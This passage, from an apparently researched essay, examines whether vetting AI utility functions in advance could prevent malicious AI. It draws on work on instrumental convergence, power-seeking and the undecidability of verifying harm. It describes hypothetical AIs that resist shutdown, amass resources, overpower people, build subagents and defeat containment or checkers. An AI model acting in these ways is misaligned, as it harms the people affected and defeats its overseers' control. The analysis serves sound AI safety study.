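# Whether filtering AI utility functions in advance could keep malicious goals out of a population of AIs

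## The proposal, and what would have to be true for it to work

A utility-function filter is a proposed safeguard against malicious artificial intelligence. Before anyone builds or releases an AI, an authority examines the AI's goal and approves or rejects it. Requiring every AI to pass is meant to prevent any AI with a malicious goal from being created. This may not work, because an approved goal still has to be built into a machine and then survive rewriting, hardware faults and copying.

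The idea seems to have no founding text. Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made an early related proposal in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005). He argued that people have to live with the competitive motives evolution gave them but can design the motives of machines, and he called for a broad political movement to regulate those motives. His aim was wider than keeping out malice, since he wanted to protect a trend toward social equality, but he also proposed to do it by controlling machines' motives.

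There are two reasons to regulate an AI's goals, even though its behaviour is much easier to observe. The first is the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that essentially any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal. In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) conclude from this that good goals will not emerge by themselves as a system gets smarter, so designers should put them in. A goal filter depends on the thesis, because if intelligence determined a system's goal, there would be little left to approve or refuse. The second reason is that an AI's preferences may outlast other features of its behaviour. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton expect this because agents generally work to keep the preferences they have.

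### Utility functions and the filter

A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for better. An agent rarely knows which outcome an act will bring, so it weights each outcome's utility by the outcome's probability and adds up the results. The total is the act's expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the formula as

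EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

where the sum runs over all outcomes o, P_A(o) is the probability of o if the agent does A, and U(o) is the utility of o. The rule of choice is to take the act with the highest expected utility.

The encyclopedia's example is a walker who thinks there is a 60% chance of rain and has to decide whether to take an umbrella. Staying dry while carrying an umbrella is worth 5, staying dry without one is worth 10, and getting wet is worth 0. Taking the umbrella scores 5 whatever the weather, and leaving it scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker takes it.

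Anyone vetting utility functions would need to check the sizes of the numbers as well as their order. If the three utilities were 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes would keep the same ranking, but leaving the umbrella would score 4.4 against 4 for taking it, so the walker would leave it behind. An inspector who checked only how an AI ranks outcomes would miss differences that decide what it does. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, never changes a choice, but reversing the signs does in this example. With the original numbers negated, taking the umbrella scores −5 and leaving it −4, so the walker leaves it behind. Choices also depend on probabilities, so approving an AI's goal doesn't amount to approving any particular behaviour. A walker with the original utilities who put the chance of rain at 30% would score leaving the umbrella at 7, and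 would leave it at home.

Now the exact version of the proposal. A filter F takes any utility function U and returns one of two verdicts, "permitted" or "forbidden". Builders may build an AI only if its function is permitted. F has to forbid every malicious function. It may forbid others as well, and a cautious one would. (It should also give the same verdict on a function and its harmless rescalings, since these describe the same preferences.)

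The proposal is meant to ensure that no AI ever has a malicious utility function, but F only checks, at one time, whether a single function is malicious as written.

The proposal assumes that an AI has a utility function to inspect. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* makes this assumption explicitly. It discusses a future goal architecture with a utility function that encodes value for states of affairs, and sets aside the reinforcement learners of its day, whose only goal was to maximise expected reward. Some doubt that powerful AI needs such an architecture. Everitt and his co-authors report Eric Drexler's view that a collection of AI tools, each doing its part of AI research, could become superhuman without including a goal-directed agent. Such a collection would have no utility function to filter, though Bostrom and others reply that the incentive to turn tools into agents may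 be too strong to resist.

### Malicious, indifferent and benign goals

Suppose an AI runs a chemical plant, and its utility function is the plant's output plus w times the change in the neighbours' welfare, where w can be positive, zero or negative. The table shows the utility of each of the AI's three options.

| Option | Output | Neighbours' welfare | Benign (w = 1) | Indifferent (w = 0) | Malicious (w = −1) |
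|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the waste | 10 | 0 | **10** | 10 | 10 |
| Dump the waste | 12 | −5 | 7 | **12** | 17 |
| Poison the wells | 9 | −10 | −1 | 9 | **19** |

The indifferent AI dumps the waste because dumping raises output, and it gives no weight to the harm that results. It would never poison the wells, because that would lower output and gain it nothing. The malicious AI poisons them because it values harm to others for its own sake. Its willingness to give up output to do harm is the mark of a malicious goal.

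A benign goal gives positive weight to others' welfare, but that weight must also be large enough. In this example, the AI still dumps at any weight below 0.4.

Macé and his co-authors use "spiteful", a term close to "malicious", for an agent that is intrinsically motivated, at least under some conditions, to frustrate other agents' preferences. The spite may be general, or it may target those who have wronged the agent or the members of some group. Because spite can be conditional, a filter has to check what the utility function assigns to situations that have not yet come up. A vengeful AI, for example, may give its neighbours' welfare a positive weight for years, until one of them wrongs it. Harmful behaviour is also a poor guide to spite, since an agent may punish cheats purely to deter cheating. Macé and his colleagues concede that the field still lacks good tests for distinguishing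 spiteful punishment from deterrence. This is a reason to inspect goals rather than conduct, provided that someone can inspect them.

In *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy draws a similar division from folklore, sorting wish-granters into literal, evil and benevolent. A literal wish-granter told to make all people happy might kill everyone, since no unhappy people would then remain. An evil one looks for the worst outcome that still technically satisfies the wish. A benevolent one does what the wisher meant and would benefit from. Yampolskiy thinks careful wording may reduce the danger from a literal wish-granter but is not enough against an antagonistic one.

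A filter in the narrow sense forbids only malicious utility functions, so it lets the waste-dumping AI through. This is a real limitation, given Omohundro's (2008) argument that harmless goals do not make an AI system harmless.

### What counts as a population

The promise concerns a whole population of AIs, which consists of separate designs by different developers, copies of one design that all run the same program, and successors that a developer or an AI builds from earlier versions. *The Selfish Machine*, an essay summarising an argument by the researcher Dan Hendrycks, gives GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini as examples of varied designs, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 as an example of a line of descent.

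New designs, copies and successors reach the filter in different ways. A new design would plausibly be submitted to the authority as a matter of course. A copy gets the same decision as its original, which is fine as long as it is an exact copy of a system that still has its approved goal. Successors are harder to filter because an AI may build them. Everitt and colleagues list subagents as a safety problem. An AI may create them to help with its task, perhaps by copying its own source code to additional machines. They carry on after someone shuts the original down and may create subagents of their own. If "build" in the rule means only "build by a human company", the rule doesn't cover any of these subagents.

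### Seven conditions

For the promise to hold, a good deal has to be true besides the existence of a good list of forbidden functions.

1. Every builder obeys the filter. "Builder" has to include governments, hobbyists, AIs that make successors, and anybody who steals a finished system and edits it.
2. The filter's operators recognise dangerous functions. Reading a function is one thing and knowing what it leads to is another. A commenter in the forum discussion *AI indifference through utility manipulation* pressed this point: people have little grasp of the space of possible outcomes, and do not fully know what they themselves want.
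3. The finished system has the goal that the authority approved. Training can go elsewhere. Macé and his co-authors suggest, for instance, that if developers select agents for outscoring their rivals, harming rivals becomes a direct route to a high score, and spite may take hold although nobody wrote it in.
4. The AI does not choose to change its goal. There is a well-known argument that it would not, because a changed goal would usually serve the present one worse.
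5. Faulty rewriting does not change the goal. An AI that means to keep its goal can still misjudge an edit to itself. Yampolskiy points out, in his article on utility function security, that an agent with 99% accuracy about the consequences of such edits would still get one decision in a hundred wrong.
6. Damage does not change the goal. Memory and processors fail occasionally, and a stored utility function is data like any other.
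7. Exceptions do not multiply. If one harmful AI does slip through, it must not copy itself, or win out over its competitors, until harmful AIs are common.

Which conditions matter depends on the proposal's goal. If the goal is that no malicious AI ever exists, the first six must hold for every system and for as long as there are AIs, and the condition about multiplying is irrelevant. Most safeguards do not meet a standard like that. A more modest version of the proposal says that malicious AIs will stay rare and weak. The first six conditions may then fail occasionally, and success depends on what happens to any malicious AIs that result. Much of the disagreement over filtering probably comes from people defending the modest claim against objections to the strict one, or the reverse.

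Several of the conditions have names in the research literature. Everitt and his co-authors list value specification (getting an AI to work towards the right goals), reliability (getting it to keep pursuing them), security against adversaries, and corrigibility, which means that the AI cooperates with attempts to fix the designers' mistakes. The filter has no counterpart to corrigibility because it is a check in advance, with no step for repair. The initial judgement therefore has to be more accurate than in a scheme that expects some mistakes and plans to correct them.

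### Yampolskiy's pathways

This list of conditions may be incomplete, and one way to check it is to start from the ways an AI could become dangerous. *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) sorts these into eight pathways by cause and timing. The cause can be someone's intent, a mistake, the environment, or the system itself acting independently, and the timing is before or after deployment. The table takes its examples from the paper and adds verdicts on which pathways an advance filter could address.

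| Cause | Timing | Example | Reach of an advance filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| On purpose | Before | A builder designs a harmful system, or an insider sabotages a sound one | Builders who submit to the check; not outlaws, and not sabotage after approval |
| On purpose | After | A hacker reverses the sign of a goal | None |
| By mistake | Before | The designers choose badly weighted or misaligned goals | Good, if the flaw shows in the function |
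| By mistake | After | A system misinterprets a spoken command | Only flaws already present in the goal |
| Environment | Before | Someone obtains a complete AI from an unknown source, such as a signal from space | Only if someone can read its goal before running it |
| Environment | After | A cosmic ray flips a bit in memory | None |
| Independently | Before | A self-improving system develops goals of its own during development | Only if the check comes again before release |
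| Independently | After | A superhuman system strips out its "friendliness" as a bias | None |

The filter works best against honest mistakes in goal design, where builders want the check to succeed and will act on a refusal. Yampolskiy thinks the most serious danger comes from people who make an AI malevolent on purpose. He argues that they can also include every other kind of unsafe component, and that little can stop them until the law makes creating malevolent AI a crime. A mandatory filter would provide such a law, but not a way to catch people who break it.

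His examples show that a small change after deployment can be enough to make an AI's goal malicious. A hacker who flips one sign in the objective of a system for curing cancer could make it maximise the number of cases. If a single stored bit marks a system as friendly, a cosmic ray could in principle reverse it, though he calls this highly unlikely. He also expects off-the-shelf AI with a "just add goals" architecture, where the buyer supplies the goal. Such a product has no complete utility function to submit for approval, so the authority would have to vet each buyer's goal as if it were a new design, or ban the product.

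The seven conditions cover every cause in Yampolskiy's taxonomy, as long as "builder" includes hackers and thieves. They also cover the multiplying of exceptions, which matches no pathway in the taxonomy. Yampolskiy considers AI systems one at a time, apart from a remark that groups of AIs may be dangerous even when each member is safe.

In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) collected 1,725 risks from 74 published documents and sorted them by cause, using a scheme adapted from Yampolskiy's taxonomy. The scheme classifies risks by which entity causes the risk, whether the outcome is intentional, and when the risk occurs. Of the risks that they could classify, 62% occur after deployment, 13% before it, and the remaining 25% span both phases or have no clear date. These figures don't measure the share of danger that a filter could not prevent, because they count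 entries in lists rather than events, and they record when a risk occurs rather than when its cause arose. A bad goal that a filter could have caught may well appear among the post-deployment risks because its harm comes later.

Yampolskiy calls the line between before and after deployment very blurry for self-improving systems, and Slattery and colleagues note that developers now deploy, monitor, retrain and update their models in continuing cycles. A filter applied "in advance" would therefore cover only the first release of such a system, unless every retrained version counts as a new build and is checked again.

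## Which goals a filter would have to exclude

If cases like the waste-dumping AI were rare, an authority might tolerate them to keep its rule against malice simple. But Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that they are closer to the normal case, because almost any goal gives a capable enough AI reasons to act in ways that hurt people. If he is right, a filter has to exclude far more than malicious goals, and it might be easier to list the goals to allow than the goals to forbid.

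### The chess robot

Omohundro's best-known example is a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. The robot can't play chess when it is switched off, so it should try to stop people from switching it off, even if no programmer gave it a survival instinct. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro says that his nine-year-old nephew easily follows this reasoning, though people at his early lectures stood up, red in the face, to object to it.

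The robot also has reasons to gather resources. It needs computing power to run its algorithms, and it could use money for chess books and tutors, as Omohundro points out in *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013). It can protect itself by spreading out copies of itself, so that losing one matters less. Buying a chess book is harmless, but the robot could also steal the money or break into other people's computers, and neither would count against it under a goal that covers only chess.

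Omohundro calls such tendencies drives, and he expects them in advanced AI systems of any design unless the designers explicitly counteract them. A filter could miss them because the harm comes from what the utility function leaves out. An inspector could read the entire chess function and find nothing objectionable.

### An AI that cares about one small place

Limiting an AI's goal to a small part of the world might not make it safe. At a meeting in London, someone suggested an AI that cares only about a small geographical area. Another person there replied that it would probably turn the rest of the universe into a factory for improving that area. *The Friendly AI Game*, a 2011 thread on the forum LessWrong, grew out of this idea. Players proposed utility functions, and other players explained how a superhuman AI with each function would go wrong.

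Suppose the AI's goal covers only a single village, but doesn't restrict where the AI can act. The village's own land and sunlight can support only so much improvement, and materials from outside could support more. The AI loses no utility by using them, because it gives no weight to whatever they were part of before. So it takes them whenever they would benefit the village more than the effort of fetching them would harm it. It turns the neighbours' farmland into mines and power stations, and if the neighbours resist, it has a reason to overpower them.

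Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved a version of this in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016). (A convergent instrumental goal is one that helps with a wide range of final goals.) Their model universe consists of separate regions. The agent assigns a utility to the state of each region and always chooses the strategy with the highest total utility. Its actions in a region can consume resources, produce them or both, and it can use resources gained in one region in another. It is indifferent to a region if it assigns the same utility to every possible state of that region.

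Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a strategy a "cheap lunch" if it produces new resources without permanently using up existing ones. Solar panels are an example, since they take energy to make but later return it. If a region the agent is indifferent to offers a cheap lunch, and the resources gained would let the agent do better elsewhere than it otherwise could, then every optimal strategy takes resources from that region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares extend the theorem to an agent that does care about the region. It still takes the resources if this raises its utility elsewhere by more than Δu, the difference in utility between the region's best and worst states. A little concern for the region therefore doesn't protect it, just as a small positive weight on the neighbours' welfare didn't stop the plant AI from dumping its waste.

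Their Bit Universe is simple enough to work through by hand. Each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, permanently destroying it and yielding one unit of energy, or spend one unit to flip a bit. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, with a weight for each region. Suppose a home region starts as 0000 and has weight 1, and a human region starts as 1011, which is how the people there like it.

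| Weight on the human region | The agent's best strategy | Human region afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Burn every human bit and turn the home region into 1111 | Destroyed |
| 0.25 | The same | Destroyed |
| 2 | Burn some home bits and use the energy to flip the human 0 | 1111 |

Even at a weight of 2, when the agent cares more about the human region than about its own, it overwrites the 0 that the people there wanted to keep. Positive weight helps only if the agent values the same things they do.

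Some critics doubt that an AI would do any of this. One argument is that trade is also useful for many goals, so an AI would trade with people instead of robbing them. The agent in the model does trade, but only while trading gains it more than taking by force. Another argument is that space contains so much energy that an AI would leave the Earth alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer that an agent can take both. The Earth would be safe only if stripping it used up more resources than the AI gained, which they find hard to believe because each square metre of the planet receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day.

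In the model, an agent stands outside a universe and finds the best strategy in it. The paper concedes that this is little help in predicting when a real system, with limited knowledge and computing power, would find such strategies.

### Counting the goals that favour power

The cheap-lunch theorem applies to one utility function at a time. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied how common the problem is among all possible goals in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They used reward functions, which assign a number to each state the agent can be in. The agent maximises its total reward over time, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. An agent with γ = 0 looks only one step ahead, and in the limit as γ approaches 1, the agent cares only about its long-run average reward.

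Here is a small decision graph of the kind they study. A robot stands at a switch. It can turn itself off for good, or it can walk into a hall and go from there to room A or room B, where it stays forever. The three final states are worth 1, 2 and 3 in some order, and the robot cares only about the long run, so its moment in the hall doesn't matter. That gives six possible reward functions.

| Off | Room A | Room B | Best choice |
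|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Turn off |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Turn off |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |

Staying on is the best choice for four of the six reward functions. With a hundred rooms instead of two, it would be the best choice for 100 of every 101. This is because the robot is on in more of the final states, even though none of the functions rewards survival itself.

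Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and they measure it with this formula:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from state s, R(s) is the reward it gets for being in s, and E is the average over the reward functions under consideration. The fraction at the front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If every reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the off state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such number, and the hall has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two.

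Their main theorem generalises the count to any reward function grouped with all the others that assign the same rewards to the states in a different order. It applies when an agent must choose between two sets of long-run outcomes and the larger set contains a copy of the smaller, meaning that swapping some states turns the smaller set into part of the larger. Whenever one reward function in the group makes the smaller set best, the same swap gives another that makes the larger set best, so the larger set is best for at least as many of them. If the larger set also has a further outcome worth choosing, it is best for more of the group, for at least some starting reward functions. In Pac-Man, for example, a player who walks into a ghost reaches a single "game over" state, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of outcomes. Staying alive is therefore best under most reward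 functions, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real score.

The proof needs strong assumptions. The environment must have finitely many states, and the agent must know which one it is in and follow an optimal policy. The two sides of the fork must match exactly, and every ordering of the rewards must count equally. Turner and colleagues expect the conclusion to hold in messier settings, but they haven't proved it. They also say they don't yet understand when an agent that seeks POWER disempowers others, which is the question that matters most for a filter.

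Even within the model, an action that leads to more POWER can be less likely to be optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's thesis, includes a small environment where one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the first has a 1/3 chance of being optimal and the second a 2/3 chance.

### How much the theorems establish

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also draws goals at random and reaches a much weaker conclusion. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia, whose desires assign a random number to each way the world could turn out. When Sia makes a one-off choice between two acts, she is exactly as likely to prefer either one, even if one of them is seizing resources. When she makes a series of choices, Gallow does find a bias toward acts that leave her more choices later, which agrees with the robot example. (He also finds a bias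 toward acts that leave less to chance, and often one toward keeping her desires.)

But an act that can lead to more choices can also be more dangerous. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. If her desires are random, she will tend to favour roulette because it can lead to more choices. Gallow adds that a bias toward an act doesn't make the act likely. People asked to pick a number up to a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but rarely choose either.

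In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that an AI won't necessarily take power at any cost just because power would help it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make the same point about countries, which can seek power without wiping out their rivals if they give even modest weight to the welfare of people in other countries.

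These replies depend on the agent having some other value that holds it back, so they don't help with the chess robot, whose utility function contains only chess. Thorstad doubts that a highly capable AI would have such a crude goal. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect every living human with tumours to speed up the research. It said it wouldn't, and gave sensible moral reasons. What a model says in a conversation is weak evidence of what it would do with real power. And if Thorstad is right, the model has values beyond the goal in its instructions, so an authority that approved "cure cancer as quickly as possible" would have approved a function that wasn't the model's real one.

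Turner no longer thinks that counts of this kind predict what trained systems will do. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) calls his own papers on the subject irrelevant counting arguments and regrets the thousands of hours he spent on them. He argues that the number of functions with some property is weak evidence of how often training produces one. He cites a neural network that learned four-digit addition from 992 examples. Almost every function that fits those examples gets most other sums wrong, yet trained networks get them right.

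The robot example is a poor basis for estimating what share of submitted goals would be dangerous, because neither builders nor training select goals at random. This objection doesn't apply to the cheap-lunch theorem, which doesn't depend on counting goals. Given one utility function and the resources within an agent's reach, the theorem states when an optimal agent will take those resources.

Thorstad also describes what a dangerous goal would look like, which is more useful for designing a filter than the idea of malice. The agent might assign far too little disvalue to human disempowerment, or it might value something else so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighs that disvalue. These two cases correspond to the two quantities in the extended theorem, the agent's potential loss, Δu, and its potential gain elsewhere.

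### Forbidden lists and permitted lists

A forbidden list lets through every utility function that isn't on it. Gallow proves that for any two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many sets of desires make the first act the more rational choice, and infinitely many others make the second. So for any harmful act, infinitely many utility functions favour it over a harmless alternative. The authority can't list these functions one at a time and has to write a rule that excludes whole classes of them.

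One such rule is to reject any function that gives others' welfare a negative weight, and an inspector could apply it by reading the function. The arguments above imply a rule that is harder to apply, which is to reject any function that gives others too little weight compared with what the AI could gain by harming them. The chemical-plant AI needed a weight of at least 0.4 to stop it dumping, but it would have needed at least 2 if dumping had raised output by 10 instead of 2. An inspector who saw only the function couldn't tell whether it was safe, because the same function could be safe at one plant and dangerous at another.

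An authority that added a prohibition whenever someone found a new way for a goal to go wrong would face a problem raised in the opening post of the *Friendly AI Game*. Its author worried that players would keep adding conditions until making a safe AI seemed to be a matter of writing a long list of special cases. Each prohibition covers a harm that someone has thought of, but a capable AI searches the remaining outcomes for whichever scores highest.

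A permitted list instead rejects every function that isn't on it. If the authority overlooks something, the usual result is that a harmless AI goes unbuilt, a much less serious mistake. Deciding what belongs on the list is difficult, because a function that nobody in the thread could break would still not be proven safe, as the opening poster also says. According to Benson-Tilsen and Soares, designers can either find a goal that gives the AI the right incentives toward the places where humans live, which means getting human values more or less right, or avoid building powerful maximisers. An authority that couldn't yet find such a goal might hope to approve only goals that require very little.

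### Whether modest goals would be safe

One way to make a goal modest is to cap the utility an AI can get from it, but a cap doesn't limit how much effort the AI will spend on making sure it succeeds. Suppose an AI's utility is 1 if it completes an errand and 0 if it doesn't. Its expected utility is then its probability of success. An AI that is 99% sure of success can still gain by raising this to 99.9%, perhaps with spare robots, guards or backup copies of itself.

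A player of the *Friendly AI Game* suggested making the AI's maximum utility very easy to reach. The AI would run inside a simulation containing something that sets its utility to the highest possible value and then halts the simulation. Other players replied that the AI would use it immediately and do nothing useful. If the designers made the maximum hard to reach, the AI would be pursuing an ordinary goal again, with the ordinary side effects.

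The AI could instead "satisfice", Herbert Simon's term for accepting any option that scores above some threshold. Benson-Tilsen and Soares aren't sure that this is safe either, since one plan sure to pass the threshold is to build a powerful agent that does the job. Satisficing is also a rule for choosing between plans rather than part of the utility function, so a filter that examined only the function couldn't distinguish a satisficer from a maximiser.

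Time limits do weaken the incentive to stay on. In the robot example, let every reward be an independent random number between 0 and 1. Staying on is better than turning off when

(1 − γ)H + γM > O

where H is the reward in the hall, M is the larger of the two room rewards and O is the reward for being off. A random number between 0 and 1 falls below any given value x in that range with probability x. The chance that staying on is best is therefore the average of the left-hand side, which comes to 1/2 + γ/6. It is 2/3 when γ = 1, matching the four cases out of six, and it falls to 1/2 when γ = 0. At γ = 0.5 it is still about 58%. The bias vanishes completely only for a robot that looks one step ahead, and such a robot can't even choose the hall for the sake of the rooms beyond it.

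A goal with a deadline, or one that rewards speed, leaves more room for planning. Gallow describes a version of Sia whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or improving her own mind would only delay the delivery, so neither would be rational. This goal is about the best candidate for a permitted list in the literature. But Thorstad quotes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which an AI has a goal of the same form, to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The AI gives everyone tumours because that is the fastest way to run the trials.

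The milk errand is safe because the shop already has milk and the quickest way to fetch it hurts nobody. If the quickest way ran through a crowd, the goal as written would give Sia no reason to avoid it. So an authority would have to approve the errand for particular circumstances, and probably for an AI with particular abilities.

Narrow goals raise similar problems. One player proposed an AI that only wants to give correct answers to yes-or-no questions in a formal language. Others replied that it might turn the solar system into computing hardware to settle a hard question, or alter people so that they ask easy questions as fast as possible. Another player's AI would do only what its designer would approve of. If it needs permission even to ask for permission, it never acts. If it may ask freely, it could find a plan whose wording persuades the designer to approve anything, or it could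 get approval for thousands of individually harmless changes that together cause a disaster.

The proposal that looked safest was an AI that lives in a simulated universe, believes that nothing else exists and works on formal problems there. But one player suggested that it might build helpers inside the simulation that don't share its belief. Another pointed out that it would be much less useful, because an AI with no information about the real world couldn't translate a book into good Finnish or advise anyone on making money. It would be closer to a theorem prover than to a general intelligence.

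Builders want powerful AI largely for open-ended work such as curing cancer, where nobody knows the method in advance and more resources nearly always help. Benson-Tilsen and Soares asked whether anyone could design a highly capable machine to pursue such a goal without giving it an incentive to amass resources or resist modification, and they had no answer. Until someone finds one, a cautious list of permitted goals would exclude most of the goals builders care about, and builders would have more reason to evade the filter as it excluded more goals.

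## Whether a goal can be checked before an AI is built

A list of permitted or forbidden goals is useful only if the authority can tell which goals belong on it. Many AI systems have no written utility function, which is a separate problem. When a builder does submit a complete one, an inspector can read it if it is a short formula, like the chemical-plant AI's. A more capable AI's utility function would probably be a long computer program that takes a description of an outcome and returns a number, and no general method can correctly sort all such programs into safe and dangerous.

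### Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to work out, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this in every case. Suppose a program H always predicted correctly. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code, then loops forever if H predicts that D will stop, and stops if H predicts that D will run forever. H would be wrong about D either way, so H can't exist.

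Henry Gordon Rice extended this result in the early 1950s to almost every question about what programs do. A property of a program is semantic if it depends only on what output the program gives for each input, however the code is written. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Rice proved that for any non-trivial semantic property, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether the program has it. "Gives some outcome a higher score because people suffer in it" is a non-trivial semantic property. "Is under a thousand lines long" is not semantic, and a checker can decide it by counting lines.

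The proof shows that a checker for such a property would also solve the halting problem:

1. Take a non-trivial semantic property P, and suppose that programs that never give any output lack it. (If they have it, use the opposite property instead.)
2. Pick a program G that has P.
3. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program M that runs T on I, ignores the result, and then runs G on M's own input.
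4. If T halts on I, M goes on to behave exactly like G, so it has P. If T never halts, M never gives any output, so it lacks P.
5. A checker that could always tell whether M has P could therefore always tell whether T halts, which is impossible.

It wouldn't be enough for the authority to require that every utility function always return a number. Consider a function that reads how many seconds of history an outcome covers and runs T on I for that many steps. It returns the neighbours' welfare if T is still running at the end, and minus their welfare if T has halted. This function always returns a number, but it rewards harm in some possible outcome if and only if T eventually halts. If T takes forty years to halt, the goal is benign until then and malicious afterwards.

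### Applying the theorem to harm

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) apply the same reasoning to an AI's actions. They imagine a procedure, Harm(R, D), that determines whether a program R will harm people, given the state of the world D. To show that no such procedure can always be right, they construct a program that runs another program T on an input I in isolation, and then harms humans. The constructed program does harm exactly when T halts on I, so a perfect harm checker would solve the halting problem.

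To extend the result to superintelligence, they assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate any other program and that its language includes at least one harmful operation. They conclude that no algorithm can let such machines run in every harmless case and stop them in every harmful one. At best, they write, the error rate could be made arbitrarily small but never zero.

Nobody is likely to submit the harmful program used in the proof for approval, since it exists only to defeat a checker. The proof shows that no single method works for every program, not that any particular AI is impossible to analyse. Still, individual cases can be very hard, even for programs far simpler than any practical AI. Alfonseca and colleagues mention Turing machines, which are simple abstract computers, with only five internal states. When they wrote, researchers believed that about 40 of these would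 run forever but couldn't prove it.

Alfonseca and colleagues also concede that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee of safety. Nobody has proved that opening a phone app won't set off a chain of events that launches a missile, and people reasonably open apps anyway. But they doubt that this confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

### Filters that reject whatever they can't verify

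A filter can keep out dangerous programs without judging every program correctly. A conservative filter does this by approving a design only when it can show that the design is safe. Rice's theorem allows this because the filter still makes mistakes, but only by rejecting safe designs. A filter that rejected everything would also keep out dangerous programs, so a conservative filter's practical value depends on how many useful designs it would approve.

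Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, propose restricting AI to designs that always stop. They point out that the theorem is about arbitrary programs, while engineers can choose what to build. If engineers start with components proved safe and combine them only in ways proved to preserve safety, they can build an unlimited number of safe designs without having to test an arbitrary one.

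A standard feed-forward neural network, which passes its input through a fixed series of layers, always stops. If its input is L bits long, there are 2^L possible inputs, and a checker could in principle run the network on each one and examine the output. The question is therefore decidable, but checking every input is usually impractical. For a 100-bit input, about a dozen characters of text, a computer testing a billion inputs a second would need about 40 trillion years.

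Melo and colleagues suggest a less demanding method, checking each output as the network produces it. If a "judge" program rejects an output, the system replaces it with a harmless one. This works for any system that always stops, as long as the judge is right, and they admit that defining the judge is the main difficulty. The method also changes the proposal, because the authority would be approving a monitor that has to run alongside the AI for as long as the AI operates.

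The guarantee is also easy to lose. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, explains that a language model that always stops can become part of an agent that doesn't, if a programmer runs the model in a loop until some task is done. The judge's approval of the model's single answers wouldn't cover what the agent does over thousands of rounds. The paper suggests a hard limit on the number of steps, after which the agent must enter one of a small set of final states. About 32 such states would be few enough for human specialists to study individually.

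They also suggest putting the limit in the utility function, as a penalty for running too long that is larger than any reward the AI could earn. An inspector could check a written function for this penalty. But the penalty only gives the AI a reason to stop, so it is a weaker safeguard than a counter that switches the AI off.

Such a filter would reject any agent that has no fixed limit on its running time or can remove that limit. It would also reject safe designs whose builders couldn't prove them safe. The agents that pass could still be harmful, since a program can do damage in one second and then stop. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that if a system always stops, its safety can be decided, but it isn't necessarily safe.

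Alfonseca and colleagues rejected restrictions of this kind for superintelligence. Engineers verify restricted programs for tasks like train scheduling. But people want superintelligence for problems such as epidemics, poverty and climate change, which Alfonseca and colleagues think require a general programming language and the state of the world as input.

This seems too strong as an objection to limits in general. Every real computer has finite memory, and an AI that had to stop after a year could still do a lot to fight an epidemic. But a limit generous enough for useful work leaves far too many cases to check one by one. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, compares the problem to chess. The game is finite, so every position has a correct assessment, but there are around 10^44 positions, too many for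 any computer to work through.

Gumbau Mezquita, in a single-author preprint, argues that no checker for general AI can have all three of these features:

- soundness, meaning that it never approves an unsafe system
- completeness, meaning that it approves every safe one
- tractability, meaning that it finishes in a reasonable time

A conservative filter gives up completeness, so this result doesn't rule it out. Gumbau Mezquita also objects that checking one finite machine isn't enough, because an AI that rewrites itself could become a different machine, and no algorithm can certify a safety property across all possible finite machines. This objection is serious for a permanent certificate, but less serious for an authority that checks one fixed design and requires a new application for each change, although proving things about successors has its own difficulties.

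### Different functions, same behaviour

The text of a utility function is an unreliable guide to behaviour, so an authority may not avoid these problems by checking only the text, even though questions about the text are decidable. Rescaling a function, for example, can change its text without changing the behaviour it produces. Potential-based reward shaping, which programmers use to speed up learning, adds points for intermediate steps without changing the best overall behaviour, but it can make a harmless function look malicious.

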